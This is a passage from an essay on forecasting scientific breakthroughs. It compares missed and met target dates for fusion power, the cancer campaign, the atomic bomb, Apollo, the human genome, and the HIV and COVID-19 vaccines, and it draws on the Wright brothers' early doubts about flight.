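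The 2036 date has better support than the 1976 date had. Researchers now know many of the genes that drive tumours and have used that knowledge to make drugs that work, so a good number of cancers have moved from level 3 to level 2. For the promise to hold, AI would have to find treatments with very large effects for nearly all the common cancers, early enough for them to be tested and used. Even if every trial went as fast as imatinib's, the last of these drugs would have to enter human testing by about 2032 to leave time for approval and for deaths to fall. Drugs for the cancers that kill the most people, such as lung, colon and pancreatic cancer, would have to show dramatic results in patients well before then. If none has done so by 2031, that will be enough to show that the 2036 date was wrong.

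## Why has fusion power stayed decades away?

Physicists understood the fusion reaction before anyone promised a power station, whereas cancer campaigners set a date for a cure before anyone knew what made a cell malignant. Physicists had known since the 1930s that light atomic nuclei release energy when they merge, and in 1952 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb that used this reaction. But nobody knew how to release the energy slowly enough to generate electricity, which puts fusion at level 2 (cause known, no working method at the needed scale).

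Forecasts of fusion power were unreliable even though the physics was known. Temming reports in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* that in February 1968 the physicist David Rose said full-scale development could begin within five years and fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that. That meant between 1993 and 2003. As of the end of 2026, no fusion plant has supplied power to a grid.

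### What a reactor has to achieve

Most designs burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and merge only if they collide at high speed, so the fuel must be hotter than 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons, and it cools if it touches a wall. Some machines hold the plasma away from the walls with magnets. Others use lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so fast that it burns before it can fly apart.

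A fusion reactor needs more than a hot plasma. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain the Lawson criterion, which relates the energy a plasma yields to its temperature, density and confinement time. Confinement time measures how well the plasma keeps its heat, and is calculated by dividing the heat in the plasma by the rate at which heat escapes. A machine needs all three at once, though a longer confinement time can make up for low density. Shubov (2021), in *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors*, combines density and temperature into pressure, and calculates that pressure multiplied by confinement time must be at least 16 bar-seconds in a reactor. A plasma at about four times atmospheric pressure would therefore need a confinement time of about four seconds.

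Physicists measure success by the gain, Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel to heat it. Q = 1 is called scientific breakeven. A power station needs a much higher gain, because it also has to run its magnets or lasers and loses energy when it turns heat into electricity.

### Fast progress, then the next obstacle

The first obstacle was that plasma leaked out of the magnetic fields meant to hold it. In the 1950s physicists tried fields of many shapes, but the plasma was much harder to contain than they had hoped, as Dean (2004) recalls in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*. In the late 1960s Soviet scientists announced far better results from the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which a current through the plasma helps to confine it. Over the next two decades, by Dean's account, tokamaks improved confinement several million-fold.

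Dean (2002) also reports that the fusion power produced in laboratories rose 100 million-fold in twenty years, to more than 10 megawatts by the mid-1990s. That is a doubling every nine months. In 1997 the Joint European Torus (JET) in England reached 16 megawatts, about two-thirds of the power heating its plasma. No magnetic machine has produced more since. Had the trend continued from there, fusion power would have reached a thousand megawatts, enough for a power station, by about 2002. The growth had come from building larger machines and finally putting tritium in them, and it stopped when governments put off building the next one.

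Solving confinement would still leave other obstacles. Fast neutrons carry about 80 percent of the energy from deuterium-tritium fusion out of the plasma and damage the surrounding structure. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*, published in May 2026, Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory in California names materials as the biggest obstacle, because reactor parts must survive this radiation for years.

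Tritium is also a problem because half of it decays every twelve years and it hardly exists in nature. Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, estimate that a one-gigawatt power station would need about 160 kilograms a year, several times the world's civilian stock. The station would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and some neutrons always escape, so the lining must also contain a material that multiplies them. Nobody has done this at the scale of a power station. Rafelski and Steinmetz consider it harder than scaling up today's plasma experiments, though they favour other fuels and are unusually pessimistic about large magnetic machines.

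### Is fusion always thirty years away?

Physicists have joked for decades that fusion is always thirty years away. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke by collecting 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that mentioned how many years remained. They separated statements about a demonstration plant, the first to send electricity to the grid, from statements about the first commercial plant. Then they fitted a curve to each group. For a demonstration plant, the curve gives these values at ten-year steps:

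| Year of the statement | Years away (fitted) | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

Takeda and his co-authors conclude that the joke is wrong and that progress is accelerating, but the implied dates are more mixed. Between 1992 and 2012 the expected date slipped by almost 29 years, so a demonstration plant seemed further away in 2012 than in 1992. Over the following decade the date stayed at 2040, as it should if forecasters understand the problem.

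The same article also fits a straight line to the statements. If everyone had kept to one fixed date, the number of years remaining would have fallen by one each year. For a demonstration plant it fell by only 0.25, so the expected date receded by about nine months every year. For a commercial plant the number fell by 0.43 a year, and the date receded by about seven months. (At one point the text gives these two slopes the wrong way round, but recalculating from the listed statements confirms the version in the article's table.)

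The straight line fits poorly, explaining about 7 percent of the variation among the demonstration-plant statements. If there were no trend, chance would produce a slope at least this far from zero about one time in five. A standard calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range for the slope of roughly −0.65 to +0.15. This range includes zero, the slope that would make the joke true, but excludes −1, the slope for a fixed date. The forecast date therefore kept moving later, though the data do not establish that fusion was getting closer.

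The curve fits better, partly because it can bend. But a parabola falls faster and faster after its peak, and this one, if extended, reaches zero in about 2031. Few people expect a demonstration plant by then, so the steady date of 2040 in the last two rows of the table is weak evidence that forecasts have settled.

The statements are a bigger problem. About a dozen of them repeat the joke, nearly all in the commercial group. Takeda and colleagues counted a 2011 book as a forecast of fifty years because its description mentioned the notion that fusion is always fifty years away, which the book was meant to dispel. They assumed that anyone who repeats such a number agrees with it, which is a poor assumption in a test of whether the joke is true. The demonstration group has errors too. One entry records a forecast of 19 years but quotes an article about a company that planned to start its machine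 in 2025 and sell reactors in the early 2030s.

Fewer than ten of the predicted dates have passed, so the collection is much better evidence of what people expected than of whether they were right. Two forecasts that fall due in 2026 differ in accuracy. In 2006 one writer correctly put commercial fusion "at least 20 years away", but in 2016 another thought it was probably ten years away.

Peter Turchi, a plasma physicist with sixty years in the field, remembers a different pattern. In a letter to Physics Today, Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power’s future*, wrote that when the research was ten years old the reactor was ten years away, after twenty years it was twenty years away, and so on. The only time scale in the problem, he suggested, was the time already spent. (A later section discusses a statistical rule that gives the same answer.)

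This is one man's recollection, and the collected statements support it only in part. Takeda's curve for commercial plants peaks at 53 years in 2001, when the research was about fifty years old. By 2022 the research was about seventy years old, but that year's commercial estimates were below thirty years. Turchi also says engineers used to tell the same thirty-year joke about electric rocket engines, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. He thinks it helped that engineers could build and test those engines quickly, whereas a useful fusion experiment is usually too large and expensive to repeat often.

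### What the 1976 plan promised for the money

Many fusion researchers reply that the forecasters assumed funding that never came. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Paz-Soldan describes the funding for much of the period as "sub-critical", meaning too low to solve all the necessary problems. Defenders of the cancer campaigners could make a similar argument, but the fusion claim is easier to check because American planners wrote down how much money they would need each year.

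The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), a forerunner of the Department of Energy, published five schedules, called Logics, in its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976).

| Schedule | Pace | First demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 until then, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | Not given |
| Logic II | Moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
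| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | Maximum effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

A faster programme would have cost less overall, because the government would have paid the laboratories' running costs for fewer years. The exception was the crash programme, Logic V, which would have cost more.

The plan became famous in a simplified form. The all-geo blog post *How to spend a lot of money on a problem* repeats the popular version, in which $9 billion a year would have brought fusion by 1990 and $1 billion a year meant "Fusion Never". The planners were less definite, writing that at the pace of Logic I a practical system "might never be built".

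Between 1978 and 1998, magnetic fusion received some 30 percent of the money Logic III required. The yearly figures in *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002* add up to about $4.6 billion for that period when converted to 1978 dollars. Spending was above the Logic II level in 1978 and 1979, but fell below it in 1980 and stayed there. In 1995 the programme received about $170 million, while Logic III called for just over $1 billion. President Carter signed an act in October 1980 for a twenty-year, $20 billion effort to build a demonstration plant, but Ronald Reagan took office three months later and, as Dean records, the government never carried it out.

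The researchers are therefore right that 1998 was not simply a failed forecast, since the date depended on funding that Congress did not provide. But people who wanted to know when fusion would arrive also needed the probability that the money would come, which the plan did not give. Conn (1999), in *Reflections on Fusion’s History*, finds that the big rises and falls in support followed outside events, and that scientific success alone never produced a large, lasting increase. A forecaster in 1976 would have had to predict the end of the energy crisis as well as the behaviour of plasma. In 1990 another panel recommended 2025 as the date for a demonstration plant, assuming that the budget would nearly double by 1996, but it fell by about a quarter. GAO (1979) may have made the most accurate official statement of the period when it told Congress that nobody knew when fusion would become commercially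 viable.

### Would the money have been enough?

We can't know whether a larger budget in the 1980s would have brought fusion power sooner, but the plan gives reasons to doubt it. Even with Logic III's money, the planners' tokamak date ranged from 1995 if the results were good to 2005 if they were disappointing. If the results were poor, the planners offered only a reassessment, with no date. They classed just four of the 21 problems they listed as physics, yet tokamaks in 1976 had heated nuclei to no more than about 17 million degrees. The planners knew that heat losses might change at higher temperatures, but the machine meant to test this, the Princeton Large Torus, had been running only since December 1975.

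The plasma's heat losses did change. In the early 1980s physicists found that a tokamak held its heat less well when they heated it harder. In 1982 a German team unexpectedly discovered a way of running the plasma that roughly doubled how long it held its heat. No planner could have scheduled either discovery. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, the one large machine in the plan that the government built, was meant to reach breakeven, where fusion power equals heating power. Its best result, in 1994, was 10.7 megawatts of fusion power, about a quarter of the heating power.

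The cost estimates also look too low. ERDA allowed $800 million, or three to four billion dollars at today's prices, for an experimental reactor that would generate electricity reliably. The closest machine today is ITER, a giant tokamak that Europe and six partner countries are building in France, and it will not generate electricity. Europe is paying a little under half the cost, and the EU's auditors put that share at €25.8 billion in October 2025, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026). Splitting the work among seven partners has made ITER more expensive than necessary, but this can hardly explain the whole difference.

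Laser fusion is a better test of the money argument, because its main machine was funded and built. The American laser programme draws on the nuclear weapons budget, and by 1998 it received $414 million a year, compared with $232 million for magnetic fusion. In 2004 Dean wrote that the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California was aimed at igniting a pellet "some time around 2010". Construction finished in 2009, but a campaign to reach ignition ended unsuccessfully in 2012, largely because the pellets did not collapse evenly enough. In December 2022, twelve years after Dean's date, a shot finally released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light.

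Tammy Ma, of the laboratory that runs NIF, told Gizmodo that the facility had achieved ignition ten times by May 2026. No other machine has reached Q = 1, but a power station based on these breakthroughs is still far off. The lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot because their builders designed them for weapons research rather than efficiency. They fire at most about three times a day, while a power station would need about ten shots a second, or 864,000 a day.

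ITER has also had steady funding, and its schedule comes closest to fitting the joke that fusion always stays the same number of years away. When the partners signed the agreement in 2006, they expected the first plasma in 2016. In 2024 the organisation published a new schedule, with research starting in 2034 and the first deuterium and tritium in 2039, so the start was again ten years away. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the machine that starts in 2034 should be more complete than the one planned for 2016. About half of the delay came before the pandemic, when problems with design, management and construction moved the start to 2025. Much of the rest came from the pandemic and from badly made parts that needed repair, and very little from new discoveries about plasma. So even an engineering project can be no closer to its expected start after 18 years when nobody has built anything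 like it before.

Since then ITER has kept to its new schedule. In July 2026 workers installed the sixth of the nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They installed the seventh in late November, and Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the last two are due by mid-2027. Assembly is easier to forecast than plasma behavior because workers have now done the same job seven times.

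Lack of money is therefore a good explanation for why no demonstration plant opened in 1998, since nobody built the machines that were supposed to come before it. But the plant might not have opened on time even with the money. The projects that were funded ran years late or missed their goals, and Logic III probably would have too.

### Company dates

Private investors now supply much of the money for fusion, and companies have set much earlier dates than governments. The companies have missed several of these dates. In 2014 the aerospace company Lockheed Martin said it could have a prototype compact reactor in five years and a working product in ten, but it produced neither. The American company Helion expected its Polaris machine to generate net electricity in 2024, but it did not. General Fusion, a Canadian company, planned to start a demonstration plant in England in 2025, but never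 built it and turned to a smaller machine in Canada.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, based in Massachusetts, has a stronger case. Its new superconducting magnets produce stronger fields, which allow a much smaller tokamak than ITER. In 2021 the company expected that by 2025 its SPARC machine would produce more fusion energy than the plasma takes in. That date has passed too, but in August 2026 its chief executive said SPARC was about 80 percent complete (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). If SPARC works, a private company will have reached Q = 1 in a tokamak before ITER is switched on.

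These misses don't prove that all the company dates are worthless. Most fusion companies were founded in about the past ten years, so only their shortest forecasts could have come due by now, and those are likely to be the most optimistic. Many of the other dates fall in the 2030s. A fair count has to wait until those dates pass, and should include the companies that have closed by then.

Even if SPARC succeeds, it will remain uncertain when fusion power will arrive. Takeda, who co-founded a fusion company, told Gizmodo that the largest obstacle is now making all the systems work together, including tritium breeding, heat extraction and remote repair, rather than plasma physics alone. Engineers cannot fully test these systems together until they have a plasma that burns for long periods, so the worst problems may still be unknown. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission presented a strategy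 for the first commercial fusion plants in the EU. Feore notes that its 2034 deadline is for putting regulations, industrial policy and finance in place, not for generating electricity.

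## Do dates hold when the science is already understood?

Some large projects with target dates have finished on time. The United States built an atomic bomb within weeks of its wartime schedule and landed men on the moon five months before President Kennedy's deadline. In *Moonshot Science*, the microbiologists Casadevall and Fang (2016) ask why these projects succeeded when the cancer campaign of 1971 failed to deliver a cure. They answer that a crash programme needs enough basic science at the start for the remaining work to be mostly engineering.

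Arthur Upton, who directed the National Cancer Institute in the late 1970s, recalled in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991) that people often asked why the war on cancer was going more slowly than the Manhattan Project or Apollo. He used to reply that the science behind those two projects had advanced far enough for planners to schedule the work in detail, whereas progress against cancer depended on further research, and nobody could predict how much would be needed.

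Physicists understood the fusion reaction and still missed their dates by decades. If dates do hold when the science is understood, "understood" must mean more than knowing the underlying cause. Documents from the time show what planners knew and didn't know when they set their dates.

### The atomic bomb

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American history, dates the announcement and confirmation of nuclear fission to January 1939. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei, so physicists soon suspected that a chain reaction was possible. In 1941 British industrial experts estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943 if no major unforeseen difficulty arose. Their estimate was about a year and a half too early.

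A better forecast came on 15 December 1942, thirteen days after physicists in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Vannevar Bush, who chaired the committee in charge of the project, sent the government a progress report, *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942). He wrote that nobody could predict when production of one bomb a month would begin. But if the project had priority for materials and staff, he saw an extremely small chance of starting before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance by the end of June 1945. The first bomb exploded in a test on 16 July 1945, and two more destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

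This was a very good forecast, given how much was still uncertain. Physicists thought uranium-235, the rare form of uranium needed for a bomb, was at least 95 percent likely to explode, but they were less sure about plutonium, which reactors make. In six months, their estimate of the smallest amount that would explode had risen from 5 to 10 kilograms to about 15 kilograms. They had three ways of producing the material and did not know which would work best. A committee of engineers favoured a method called diffusion and doubted that the electromagnetic method was practical at its existing capacity. The electromagnetic plant later did the final enrichment of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

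The Manhattan Project's worst scientific surprise came in 1944, when physicists found that plutonium from reactors gives off too many stray neutrons for the simplest design, a gun that fires one piece of the metal into another. The bomb would only fizzle, so they had to use implosion, which crushes the plutonium with explosives from all sides. General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, reported in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that unsolved scientific difficulties had ended hopes of an implosion bomb in the late spring of 1945. He also expected the first uranium gun bomb in about August, and it was ready almost exactly when he expected. The implosion bomb was tested in July, some weeks after the date Groves had given up. He could date the gun bomb, which posed no open scientific question, more precisely than the implosion bomb.

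Heavy government spending also kept the project on schedule. Bush estimated the total cost at about $400 million, but it came to around $2 billion. Much of the money went toward building several kinds of plant at once, so that the failure of one would not stop the project.

### The moon landing

On 25 May 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the moon and bringing him back "before this decade is out". Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969. Kennedy's date was a target, but it rested on a forecast. In February 1961 a working group led by the NASA engineer George Low had reported that "no invention or breakthrough is believed to be required", according to Logsdon's history of the programme, *Project Apollo*. The group thought a landing could take place between 1968 and 1971.

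After the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit in April 1961, the White House wanted a contest in space that the United States could win. NASA said that with a determined national effort the first attempt at a Moon landing might come in 1967, and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun said 1967 or 1968. Kennedy set the deadline at the end of the decade, which gave the engineers about two years more than their earliest date. The cancer campaigners had no comparable estimate to which they could add a margin.

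Casadevall and Fang point out that Apollo relied on Newton's physics and on German missile work of the 1940s. But the engineers did not yet have the machines. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history, a landing required a rocket that could send at least 27,200 kilograms away from the earth, while the one in NASA's budget could send 8,000 at most. When Kennedy spoke to Congress, the country had made only one human spaceflight, which lasted 15 minutes. Six months later his science adviser complained that none of the crucial hardware had got beyond the study phase.

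When Low's group wrote that no breakthrough was necessary, NASA had not yet decided how to get to the moon. The group had described two ways, a direct flight in an enormous rocket and a journey in which spacecraft would first refuel in orbit around the earth. In 1962 NASA chose a third, in which a small lander leaves the main ship in orbit around the moon and later rejoins it. But the group had good reason to think that at least two routes would work, and NASA needed only one.

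The intermediate dates were much less accurate than the final one. NASA's *George Low Spurred Moon Landings* lists the group's predictions as three people orbiting the earth in 1965, orbiting the moon in 1967, and landing on it in 1968 or 1969. An Apollo craft first carried three astronauts into orbit in October 1968, three years late, after a launch-pad fire had killed a crew in January 1967. Low then decided to send the next crew around the moon in December 1968, earlier than planned, and the landing followed seven months later, although anyone checking the schedule in 1967 would have thought the landing date hopeless.

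The cost estimate was again far too low. Low's group expected a landing programme to cost $7 billion, but Apollo cost about $25 billion. Both the bomb and the moon landing arrived roughly on schedule but cost several times the first estimate. The 1976 fusion plan was underfunded, so it never had the chance to meet its dates with extra money.

### The human genome

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read all the DNA in a human cell, began in 1990 with a plan to finish in 2005 for about $3 billion. By 1990, as Casadevall and Fang note, biologists knew that DNA carries heredity, knew its structure and had several techniques for reading it. A British team had already published the complete sequence of the Epstein-Barr virus, about 172,000 letters long, in 1984. The human genome has about three billion letters, so the project had to do more than 17,000 times as much of the same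 kind of work, and more cheaply.

Competition from a private company, Celera, helped speed up the project. In 1998 its leaders moved the end date forward to 2003, and in April 2003 they announced that they had finished, two years before the original date of 2005. They had read nearly all of the part of the genome that contains most genes. About 8 percent of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not piece together, stayed unread until another group published it in 2022. If the goal is taken literally as the whole genome, it was met seventeen years late.

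The medical forecasts did much worse. When scientists announced a rough draft of the genome in June 2000, the project's leader, Francis Collins, expected genetic diagnosis within ten years and the first treatments perhaps five years later. He thought a complete transformation of treatment might take another 15 or 20 years. Doctors now use sequencing to diagnose rare diseases and to choose drugs for some cancers, and regulators approved the first gene-editing treatment, for sickle cell disease, at the end of 2023. But most people with diabetes, high blood pressure or depression still take drugs that researchers found without using the genome.

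Collins's medical dates depended on how genes contribute to common diseases, which nobody knew in 2000. Later studies found that hundreds or thousands of small differences in DNA each change a person's risk slightly, so there is often no single faulty gene to repair. Researchers could read the sequence by scaling up a method that worked, but they still did not know the cause of many common diseases. Casadevall and Fang are right to count the sequence as a success, but that success doesn't extend to the cures that people hoped would follow.

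### An HIV vaccine in two years

On 23 April 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV, which French scientists had isolated the year before. Later accounts often say that she promised a vaccine within two years. For example, the Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words* describes a hope that one "could be produced" in that time. Her written statement, which her colleague McGinnis (1984) circulated two weeks later, is more modest: "We hope to have such a vaccine ready for testing in about two years."

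American regulators allowed the first human trial of a candidate vaccine in 1987, only about a year later than forecast. *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), the official paper for the press, made a bigger mistake when it predicted that the discovery "will lead to an effective vaccine". It gave no date, but reporters and patients could easily assume that a successful vaccine would soon follow the tests. More than forty years later, there is still no approved HIV vaccine. In the most encouraging large trial, which reported in 2009, the vaccine cut infections by about 31 percent, too little for general use.

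In 1984, researchers could grow the virus in bulk. They knew that it was a retrovirus, which copies its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects, and that it kills T-cells, which direct the body's defences. This was level 2 on the scale of understanding, where the cause is known but there is no working method.

Researchers did not know which immune response, if any, would protect people from HIV. Most vaccines imitate an infection that many people survive. Someone who has recovered from measles rarely catches it again, which shows that the body can defeat the virus and gives researchers a response to copy. Nobody was known to have cleared HIV. The press paper reported that about 90 percent of the AIDS patients tested had high levels of antibodies to the virus. This was a warning, because antibodies are often a sign of protection, yet these patients were dying. Scientists later found that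 HIV also changes so quickly that antibodies against one version may not work against the next.

A blood test could use the same antibodies that should have worried vaccine makers. Heckler said in the same statement that she hoped a test would be widely available within about six months, and regulators licensed one after ten months. Drugs also came fairly quickly, with the first, AZT, reaching patients in 1987. Casadevall and Fang use AZT as an example of prepared science, since a chemist had made the compound in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment. Their case has a serious gap because they do not discuss the vaccine, whose researchers had the same basic knowledge of the virus as the drug developers. A forecaster therefore has to ask whether scientists understand what a particular remedy must do, as well as whether they understand the disease.

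### A COVID-19 vaccine sooner than experts expected

In late June 2020, Kane, Moyer and colleagues asked 28 vaccine specialists, half of them with at least 25 years of experience, for their earliest, best-guess and latest dates for three milestones (*Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, 2020). The table compares their typical answers, as reported in the McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion*, with what happened.

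| Milestone in the US or Canada | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results from a trial of at least 5,000 people | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | November 2020 |
| Vaccine for people at highest risk | February 2021 | March/April 2021 | December 2021 | December 2020 |
| Vaccine for the general public | June 2021 | September/October 2021 | July 2022 | Spring 2021 |

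All three milestones came before the typical expert's soonest date. The experts also saw a 40 percent chance that the first large trial would fail to show a benefit, but the first trial to report found the vaccine about 95 percent effective. In *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (2022), Kane, Moyer and colleagues asked about 2,000 members of the public similar questions, and the typical answers were also too late. Officials had been giving a date of early 2021 in the media, which proved more accurate than either group's answers.

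Other forecasts from that summer were also too late. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* (McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, 2022) combined the forecasts of vaccine experts and trained forecasters. In June and July, the middle of the combined forecast for approval in the US or the European Union fell in the spring of 2021. (The manuscript has 2020, which is clearly a misprint.) The Center for Global Development's *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, a model built on interviews with experts, gave a 50 percent chance of approval by the end of April 2021. It is hard to fault such forecasts on one outcome, because approval in December 2020 was early but well within their range. An error of several months is also small compared with the error in predicting an HIV vaccine, which still does not exist.

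Scientists had much better reasons to expect success this time. Casadevall and Fang recount that during the SARS outbreak of 2003, scientists read the genome of a closely related coronavirus within weeks and made antibodies that blocked it within months. These antibodies attach to the spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells, so vaccine makers in 2020 already had a target. Most people who caught COVID-19 recovered. In May 2020 researchers reported that monkeys that had recovered resisted a second infection, and early vaccine trials were producing antibodies in people. The method was less certain, because no regulator had approved a vaccine made with messenger RNA, the technology behind the first two COVID-19 vaccines approved in the US.

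The history of vaccine development gave experts reason to be cautious. A 2020 review, *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2*, gives development times of 15 years for the rotavirus vaccine and 28 for influenza. It puts typical failure rates at 30 percent in the first phase of human trials, 69 percent in the second, 42 percent in the third, and 15 percent at approval. At these rates, a candidate entering human trials has about a one in nine chance of being approved.

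But the world needed only one vaccine to succeed. When Kane and colleagues ran their survey, 11 candidates were in phase 1 trials, eight in phase 2 and three in phase 3. If each had the usual chance of success and their results were independent, the probability that all 22 would fail was about 1 percent. The results were not independent, because many candidates targeted the spike protein and would have failed together if that had been the wrong target. So the evidence that immunity to the spike protects people mattered more than the number of candidates.

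The usual development times also include long delays that have little to do with science. In *Barriers Influencing Vaccine Development Timelines*, experts ranked poor financial returns as the biggest obstacle to ordinary vaccines, ahead of gaps in knowledge about the germ. In 2020 governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether they worked, and companies overlapped stages of development that they would normally run one after another. The virus was also spreading so fast that the trials soon recorded enough infections to show whether the vaccines worked.

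### Is "understood" a label for what worked?

Casadevall and Fang discuss only a few famous cases whose outcomes they already knew, so hindsight may have shaped their view of how well the science was understood beforehand. If the implosion bomb had failed, historians might now say that the physics was obviously not understood well enough in 1942.

A fairer test uses judgements that people wrote down before the outcome, and some of these support the claim. Low's group said in 1961 that reaching the moon needed no breakthrough, and Spiegelman said that cancer researchers lacked their equivalent of Newton's laws. But the campaigners of 1971 and the officials who predicted an effective HIV vaccine also believed that enough was known. A confident statement that the science is ready is therefore weak evidence on its own. Low's statement was stronger evidence because it included weights, rockets,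 costs and stages that other engineers could check. The 1984 press paper described the virus in some detail but gave no evidence that any immune response could stop it.

Memories of what people expected are also unreliable. Vincent DeVita, who directed the National Cancer Institute in the 1980s, wrote in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* that the hope of success by 1976 was too optimistic "and everyone knew that", but very few people said so while Congress was adopting the date.

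A different objection is that people have often found remedies without understanding them. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave each of six pairs of sailors with scurvy a different treatment, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered much faster than the rest. The Royal Navy began supplying lemon juice to the whole fleet in 1795, but chemists did not identify vitamin C until the early 1930s. Surgeons began using ether as an anaesthetic in 1846, and scientists still disagree about exactly how such drugs cause unconsciousness.

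A remedy that works is a better basis for a date than a theory of the disease. Nobody in 1740 had grounds for predicting James Lind's finding that citrus fruit cured scurvy. After his experiment, an admiral could have set a realistic date for supplying the fleet with citrus without knowing anything about vitamins.

Not knowing why lemons prevented scurvy still caused harm. In the nineteenth century the navy replaced lemons with West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and its processing and storage of the juice destroyed much of what there was. When scurvy returned on polar expeditions, some doctors, unable to tell that the new juice was different, blamed tainted meat.

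### What a forecaster can check in advance

The best evidence that a date will hold is a small working version, such as the Chicago pile or the sequence of a virus. It is most useful when the full-sized version will behave the same way. Reading the billionth letter of DNA is much like reading the thousandth, but fusion researchers found that a hotter plasma can lose heat in ways a cooler one does not. For a vaccine, a good substitute for a working version is a person or animal that has fought off the infection and become immune.

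A forecaster can also ask for a list of the remaining steps and check whether anyone has done something similar to each one. Building a rocket four times as powerful is difficult, but engineers who have built smaller ones can estimate how long it will take. If one of the steps is to discover what protects people from a virus, the final date is unreliable, however detailed the plan for the other steps.

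It also helps to count the alternative routes that would not all fail for the same reason. NASA had more than one way to reach the moon. HIV researchers have tried many vaccines, but they designed all of them without knowing what protects people, so the number of candidates was less reassuring than it looked.

In 1984 these checks would have supported a date for the blood test but not for a vaccine. In 2020 they would have supported an earlier date than the experts gave. But these judgments benefit from hindsight. In a proper trial, people who don't know the outcomes would rate many old projects, including obscure failures, using documents from the time.

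Even a careful list of difficulties can omit one that nobody has imagined. In 1942 nobody knew how many stray neutrons reactor-made plutonium would give off. In 1944 the Manhattan Project discovered that it gave off too many for the gun design. If the project had relied on plutonium and that design alone, it would have been left without a workable bomb.

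## How often do breakthroughs come sooner than experts expected?

Experts can overestimate how long a breakthrough will take, as well as underestimate it. In November 1908 the American inventor Wilbur Wright told a French audience that in 1901 he had predicted to his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. According to *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)*, he added that he had "avoided all predictions" ever since.

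### Powered flight

Wilbur repeated his remark from memory in France seven years later, and accounts differ on how long he had thought flight would take. In testimony for a patent case he said he had thought it would not come in the brothers' lifetime, and Orville's biographer Fred Kelly put it at a thousand years. In every version, he was discouraged when the brothers came home from their gliding trials in August 1901. Their new glider had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, and in turns it sometimes swung the wrong way.

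A few weeks later Wilbur gave a lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), to engineers in Chicago. Octave Chanute, the engineer who introduced him, said that people who looked into flight had soon concluded the great obstacle was the lack of a light enough motor. Wilbur thought that wings and engines were already nearly good enough, and that the main problem was balancing and steering the machine in the air. He expected the age of flying machines to begin once someone solved that problem.

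Wilbur was right about this. In late 1901 the brothers measured the lift of some 200 small wings in a homemade wind tunnel. In the autumn of 1902 they found the missing idea: linking a movable rudder to the control that twisted the wings, so the pilot could bank and turn without sliding into a spin. They added a 12-horsepower engine and flew on 17 December 1903. A close reader of the lecture might have guessed that flight was near, since one main problem remained and the brothers could test cheap gliders hundreds of times in a season, but Wilbur knew all this better than anyone and had still expected a long wait.

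The *New York Times* was much further off. In October 1903 it suggested in an editorial that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in "one million to 10 million years", as *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* quotes it. The Wrights flew ten weeks later. The editorial was mostly sarcasm, prompted by the crash of a machine that Samuel Langley had built with $50,000 from the War Department. Langley's engine was more than four times as powerful as the Wrights', but he had done little about control. The writer therefore judged the whole problem by an expensive attempt to solve the wrong part of it. (The same list begins with a statement by the physicist Lord Kelvin in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. That sentence has no reliable source, though in 1896 Kelvin did write that he had no faith in any aerial navigation except ballooning.)

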